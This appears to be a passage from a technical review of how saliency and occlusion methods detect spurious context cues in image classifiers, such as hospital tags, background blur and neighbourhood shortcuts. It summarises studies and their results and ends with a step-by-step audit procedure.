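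Combining maps by position over a dataset also requires the cue to stay in the same place. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) criticises an earlier method for assuming that it does. That assumption would fail badly on the digit benchmark, where the texture switches between the two halves of the background. Averaging even perfect maps would make both halves look about equally important.

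When a cue appears in different places, one can group the saliency by what it falls on. Hoyer and colleagues did this for a segmentation network on 500 street scenes, using the label of every context pixel. Bicycles received 22% of the context saliency where the network correctly recognised a rider, and 10% where it mistook a rider for a pedestrian. To allow for things that are common nearby, they also compared the averages for each class with the mix of labels in a band around the objects. For riders, the saliency was much more concentrated on bicycles than the surroundings would predict.

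## Can these methods reveal a context cue that nobody suspected?

Occlusion-based methods can sometimes reveal an unsuspected cue, but someone has to map an image that contains it and then recognise what the map shows. In a benchmark, researchers know where the planted cue is and can measure how much saliency falls on it. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier doesn't know where a cue might be or which of thousands of images to inspect. If a map highlights the snow beside a bear, the classifier may be using the snow as a cue, or the highlight may be noise or a reaction to the patch that covered the snow.

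### Known and unknown cues

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knee X-rays and distinguish ten dog breeds. To bias a classifier, they added one of three cues (a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

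They then added each cue to images that the classifier had put in other classes. If more than 85% of these images switched to the cue's class, they counted the classifier as biased. If fewer than 10% switched, for every class and every cue, they counted it as normal.

They tested four saliency methods, all gradient-based: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network. They scored the maps with four measures:

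- The known-cue measure (K-SSD) compares the biased classifier's map of an image containing the cue with a mask that gives all the importance to the cue.
- The cause-for-concern measure (CCM) compares the biased and normal classifiers' maps of images without the cue. If the maps are similar, someone who sees only such images gets no warning.
- The false alarm measure (FAM) compares the two classifiers' maps of images with the cue.
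- A variant, FAM-GT, compares the normal classifier's map with the cue's mask, although that classifier doesn't use the cue.

All four use structural similarity. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows how well the maps matched the hospital tag for the biased classifier (K-SSD) and the normal one (FAM-GT).

| Method | Hands: biased / normal | Knees: biased / normal | Dogs: biased / normal |
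|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps matched the tag fairly well when the classifier used it, but often almost as well when it didn't. For dogs, the plain gradient matched the tag better in the normal classifier than in the one that used the tag. The measure may explain part of this. The mask is black except for a small tag, so any mostly dark map will resemble it. Schaaf and colleagues measured the share of saliency instead, and it stayed low for the ball in their unbiased networks.

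For images without the tag, the biased and normal classifiers' maps had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 with the first three methods and 0.64 to 0.75 with Guided Backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods don't reveal an unknown cue. It's unclear whether the bias caused the lower similarities, because the maps of two normal classifiers trained from different random starts might differ just as much. An auditor also usually has only one classifier, and so has no second map to compare.

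The maps failed most clearly on the blurred background, even though the researchers knew the cue. Their match with the mask was only 0.13 to 0.35, compared with 0.47 to 0.88 for the tag. The size of this failure is uncertain, because an appendix table lists 0.49 to 0.92 for blurred hand X-rays under a label that the paper doesn't explain. Blur is also hard to identify from a map. A bright background suggests that something there matters, but few people would guess that it is the blur.

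Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and warned some participants about possible spurious cues. They tested SmoothGrad maps, lists of influential training images, and TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user names, such as "hospital tag". The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Not warned: normal / biased | Warned: normal / biased |
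|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 4 | 3 / 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 / 3 | 4 / 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 |
| TCAV | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |

Only participants who were warned and saw TCAV results rejected the biased classifier. But TCAV can't find an unsuspected cue, because the user has to name the concept first. Participants who weren't warned rated the biased classifier one point lower when they saw SmoothGrad maps, but their rating of 3 was only the middle of the scale. One-point differences should also be read cautiously, since warned participants who saw no explanations preferred the biased classifier.

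### How far the result applies to occlusion

Adebayo and colleagues did not test an occlusion method, so we can only infer that their result applies to occlusion. The inference is strong for images without the cue, because an occlusion map can't mark a tag that isn't there.

Occlusion can also miss a cue such as background blur. Covering one patch of a blurred background leaves the rest blurred, so the classifier's score may hardly change. Covering the whole background in grey removes its objects and colours along with the blur, so a drop in the score wouldn't show which of them mattered. Replacing the background with a blurred copy of itself would leave the cue almost unchanged.

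LIME could have trouble even with the tag, because it needs a segment that isolates the cue. Adebayo and colleagues segmented images for another method with the same requirement, and the tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples. The segmentation didn't work for stripes or blur.

The argument is much weaker for false alarms. If a classifier ignores the tag, covering it should change the score only if the cover itself affects the score, which the control with two fills can help expose. A gradient map, by contrast, may highlight the tag because of its sharp edges.

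People also have to interpret the map, whichever method produced it. In the husky experiment, LIME helped many students notice the snow. But snow is large, familiar and easy to name, so this result is weak evidence that they would have noticed a slight blur.

### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that these measures can't distinguish good maps from useless ones. They made artificial maps for a task with hearts and ovals in which the cue was a stripe. Ideal maps marked the stripe for biased models and the shape for clean ones, while random maps contained only noise. The ideal maps had a known-cue score of 1.000 and a cause-for-concern score of 0.991, and the random maps had scores of 0.965 and 0.996.

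Their alternative is to test whether a second classifier can tell from a map whether the model behind it is biased:

1. Train 100 biased and 100 clean models for each cue.
2. Make maps with 70 models from each group, and train the second classifier to tell the groups apart.
3. Test it on maps from the remaining 30 models in each group. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and 0.5 is chance.

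The idea comes from information theory. If the second classifier is as good as possible, its average loss in bits is

$$\ell \approx 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if biased and clean models produce the same distribution of maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead, because the second classifier is rarely good enough for this approximation. The ideal maps scored 0.823 and the random ones 0.512.

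They then tested Integrated Gradients on classifiers for two sets of computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole image. The columns headed "unrelated" cover only images that lack the cue and belong to other classes.

| Cue | dSprites: all | dSprites: unrelated | 3dshapes: all | 3dshapes: unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
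| Square | 0.799 | 0.590 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stripe | 0.831 | 0.689 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| Noise | 0.717 | 0.610 | 0.987 | 0.984 |

On 3dshapes, the second classifier could nearly always identify a biased model, even when the maps came from unrelated images and looked normal to people. So the maps can contain information about a bias that people don't see.

An auditor would struggle to use this information, because the second classifier learned from 140 models whose bias was already known, and no such collection exists for an unsuspected cue. It's also unclear what the second classifier detected. The biased and clean models had learned from different training images, which may have changed their maps in other ways. The ideal maps scored only 0.492 on unrelated images, because by design they contained no sign of the bias on those images. A score of 1.00 on such images must come from some other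 difference between the models. Repeating the experiment with occlusion maps would show whether they contain similar information.

### Adding up saliency over many images

Adding up many maps can make a cue visible without a second classifier, as the riders and bicycles in the street scenes showed. For those scenes, from the Cityscapes dataset, Hoyer and colleagues applied grid saliency to DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network. If $M_i(p)$ is the saliency of context pixel $p$ in map $i$, and $L_i(p)$ is the pixel's label, the share of saliency that falls on label $\ell$ is

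$$A(\ell)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_{p:\,L_i(p)=\ell}M_i(p)}{\sum_i\sum_p M_i(p)}.$$

They computed these shares separately for correct predictions and for each common error. The table gives some of them in percent.

| Object | Network's label | Bicycle | Motorcycle | Building | Vegetation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22 | 3 | 11 | 9 |
| Rider | Person | 10 | 1 | 24 | 10 |
| Person | Person | 3 | 0 | 22 | 15 |
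| Person | Rider | 18 | 2 | 13 | 10 |
| Bicycle | Bicycle | 6 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
| Bicycle | Motorcycle | 27 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Pole | Pole | 2 | 0 | 23 | 28 |
| Pole | Vegetation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 63 |

The bicycles' share fell when the network misclassified riders as persons, and rose from 3% to 18% when it misclassified persons as riders. This suggests that a nearby bicycle makes the network more likely to predict "rider".

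The scenes could also explain some of the difference, since people whom the network mistakes for riders may stand near bicycles more often. Repeating the comparison with a band around the objects for each kind of error would help separate the two explanations.

This method condenses hundreds of maps into a few numbers, so a label can stand out even if nobody suspected it. But it can only find cues that have a label. A watermark or a blurred background would be counted as part of "building" or "road".

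A single map can then suggest a more specific cue. In one scene, the network labelled a pedestrian's head, shoulders and arms as "rider" and the rest of the body as "person". The map for "rider" highlighted the arms and the handles of a stroller, which few people would have listed as a likely cue. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the pose of the arms caused the error, perhaps along with the resemblance between stroller and bicycle handles.

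### Removing one token at a time

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) developed a way to search a large dataset in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*. Their method resembles a sliding patch but deletes tokens instead of covering pixels, so it needs no fill. For a vision transformer that divides the image into 196 tokens, they delete each token in turn and record the drop in the probability of the correct class:

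$$\Delta_k=\hat y-\hat y_{-k}.$$

They compare the drops outside the object's bounding box with those inside it. The average index, A-TSI, divides the mean drop outside by the mean drop inside. The maximum index, M-TSI, does the same with the largest drops:

$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\max_{k\,\text{outside}}\Delta_k}{\max_{k\,\text{inside}}\Delta_k}.$$

An M-TSI above 1 means the most influential token lies in the context. An auditor can therefore sort thousands of images by M-TSI and inspect the highest-scoring ones.

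Kang and colleagues applied the method to the ImageNet validation set, after excluding 11,221 images in which the box covered nearly the whole image. They tested three image classifiers with the same architecture. One learned from labels throughout, while the other two, DINO and MAE, first trained on images without labels. The table gives the average M-TSI.

| Images | Supervised | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|
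| All three models correct (26,317 images) | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| At least one model wrong (12,458 images) | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| All correct, large objects (121–160 tokens) | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
| At least one wrong, large objects | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

They conclude that models rely more on context in images that they misclassify. However, the supervised model and MAE show the reverse for large objects, and A-TSI also indicates the reverse for both models over all images.

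Small objects raise M-TSI partly by chance. If the drops were pure noise, the most influential token would lie outside a 20-token object in 176 of 196 cases, or 90%. For a 140-token object, the figure would be 29%. A fairer ranking would compare only images with objects of similar size.

Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring images and found watermarks, people in images labelled with sports equipment, and balls so small that the models seemed to infer them from the scene. Among correctly classified images, "ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" were the top three classes for every model. Nobody had planted these cues, so these findings are closer to discovery than the benchmark results are.

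Some high scores did not indicate a spurious cue. In one image of a rapeseed field, the box covered only a few of the plants, so the other plants counted as context. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the scores against known spurious cues. They also applied the method to mammograms and show examples in which tissue outside the breast was important to a classifier, but these examples don't show how often this happens.

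To compare their maps with Grad-CAM, they removed the 20 tokens that each method ranked highest. The supervised model's confidence fell by 0.20 with their ranking and by 0.11 with Grad-CAM's. Their ranking had a similar advantage on the other two models. Like other deletion scores, this test favours a method that ranks tokens by the effect of deleting them.

The method also shares the sliding patch's problem with redundancy. Removing the single most influential token lowered the supervised model's confidence by only 0.06 on average.

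### Hiding whole clusters

Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) reduce this problem in *Concept Regions Matter* by hiding all similar patches together. Their method, Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI), works on CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes:

1. Take the list of numbers that CLIP's image encoder computes for each patch.
2. Group similar patches with K-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Agarwal and colleagues show examples with seven clusters.
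3. Hide one cluster by blocking attention to its patches in every layer of the encoder.
4. Measure how far the similarity between image and text falls: $\Delta s_k=s-s_k$.
5. Divide each cluster's drop by the sum of all the drops, and give every patch in the cluster that value.

If all the snow falls into one cluster, the method removes it all at once, wherever it lies in the image. The method can still miss the snow if another cluster, such as dark water, supplies the same evidence. The division in step 5 can also exaggerate small effects. For example, if two clusters have drops of 0.05 and −0.04, their weights become 5 and −4.

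The table compares CCI with two gradient-based methods on ImageNet, using CLIP's accuracy as pixels disappear or return.

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.342 | 0.268 |
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.246 | 0.384 |
| CCI | 0.181 | 0.418 |

CCI also did best at matching images with captions on COCO, another photograph collection. Agarwal and colleagues name RISE as a baseline, but their main tables don't include its scores, so the advantage of clusters over random masks is unclear.

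They then used the maps to sort CLIP's errors. For each wrong prediction, they used masks from a segmentation model to check whether the map overlapped more with the object or the background. On CounterAnimals, CLIP misclassified 32.1% of the images with common backgrounds and 46.6% of those with uncommon ones. They attribute only 6.23% and 7.26% to the background. GPT-4o judged most of the other errors to be confusions between similar animals.

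If these are shares of the errors, background-driven errors affect about 2.0% of the first set and 3.4% of the second. They would then account for 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap, a much smaller share than in Rubinstein and colleagues' test on grey. The sorting rule may explain some of this difference. If CLIP gives jaguar and cheetah similar scores and the grass determines which is higher, the map may still be brightest over the animal, so the error doesn't count as background-driven.

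Agarwal and colleagues also built COVAR, a test set with more control over the background. They used an image-editing model to place objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 settings each. CLIP's accuracy fell by 23.8 points on average, and the share of background-driven errors was 15.6%. When they also changed the object's size, the share rose to 33.9%. The editing could account for some of the lost accuracy.

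### Confirming a suspected cue

A map only suggests which cue to test. To confirm that the classifier relies on it, an auditor can edit the images in two directions. The first is to remove the cue and measure the average drop, $\Delta_q(x)$. The second is to add it to images of other classes and count how many switch:

$$F=P\big(\hat c(x^{+q})=c \,\big|\, \hat c(x)\neq c\big).$$

Here $x^{+q}$ is the image with the cue added, $\hat c$ is the predicted class and $c$ is the class that the cue seems to support. Adebayo and colleagues used this score to identify their biased classifiers. A test that only removes cues can miss a redundant one.

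Both edits need a control. Suppose that adding a watermark to 500 dog pictures makes a classifier label 200 of them "cat", while adding an unrelated logo of the same size in the same position does so for 15. Of the 40-percentage-point effect, about 37 points are then due to the watermark itself, and the other 3 are due to covering that part of the picture with any mark.

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) pair this kind of test with a remedy. Kang and colleagues describe this line of work as removing particular features from an image and recording how the prediction changes. According to Adebayo and colleagues, Plumb's method identifies associations that a model may have learned, detects which are spurious and then adds training data to weaken the spurious ones.

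Another option is to change only the object's surroundings and leave its own pixels alone. *Neighbourhood Shortcuts in Building Damage Assessment from Very-High-Resolution Satellite Imagery* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2026) applies this to nine models that assess buildings after disasters, including segmentation networks and classifiers that receive a crop around each building. Damage tends to cluster, so a model can score well by relying on the neighbourhood.

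They first looked for the problem without editing anything. Only 3.6% of the buildings in the test set differed clearly from their neighbours in damage, so errors on them hardly affected overall accuracy. Yet every model missed between a third and a half of the damaged buildings that stood among intact ones.

They then moved intact buildings onto open ground in damaged neighbourhoods. In events other than floods, the models classified 73 to 87% of these buildings as damaged. Because the buildings' pixels were unchanged, this is much stronger evidence that the models rely on surroundings than a bright saliency map is. Moving buildings into other intact neighbourhoods is the natural control for the effect of the move itself.

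A confirmed cue may still be legitimate. In floods, for example, the damage scale counts a building surrounded by water as damaged, so the surroundings are part of the label's definition.

Edited images are a less reliable test once a model has trained on similar edits. Guo and colleagues report that a model retrained on artificial scenes with one damaged building detected 88% of the damaged buildings in such scenes, but became no more accurate on real buildings whose condition differed from their neighbours'. The model had probably learned what the edited images looked like.

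### An order of checks for an auditor

It makes sense to start with cheap tests over many images and save manual editing for the few cues that survive them:

1. Measure whether context matters at all, with a background swap like the ImageNet-9 test. Also compare accuracy on natural images where object and context disagree.
2. Sharpen, blur, recolour and brighten whole images, and see which classes change. Occlusion maps can easily miss cues of this kind.
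3. Cover the object and leave the context visible, to find context cues that are redundant when the object is in view.
4. Make maps for correct predictions and errors in every class, always for the class that the model predicted. Use several patch sizes, or hide clusters of similar patches.
5. Add up the saliency by label, and compare each label's share with its area. Then inspect the images with the most context saliency, including some without a usable label, and write down possible cues.
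6. Repeat the suspicious maps with the control with two fills, to rule out a reaction to the cover.
7. Remove each remaining cue, add it to other classes, and compare both changes with those from an unrelated edit of the same size.
8. Count how often the cue and the class occur together in the training data, and check whether the same link holds where the classifier will be used.
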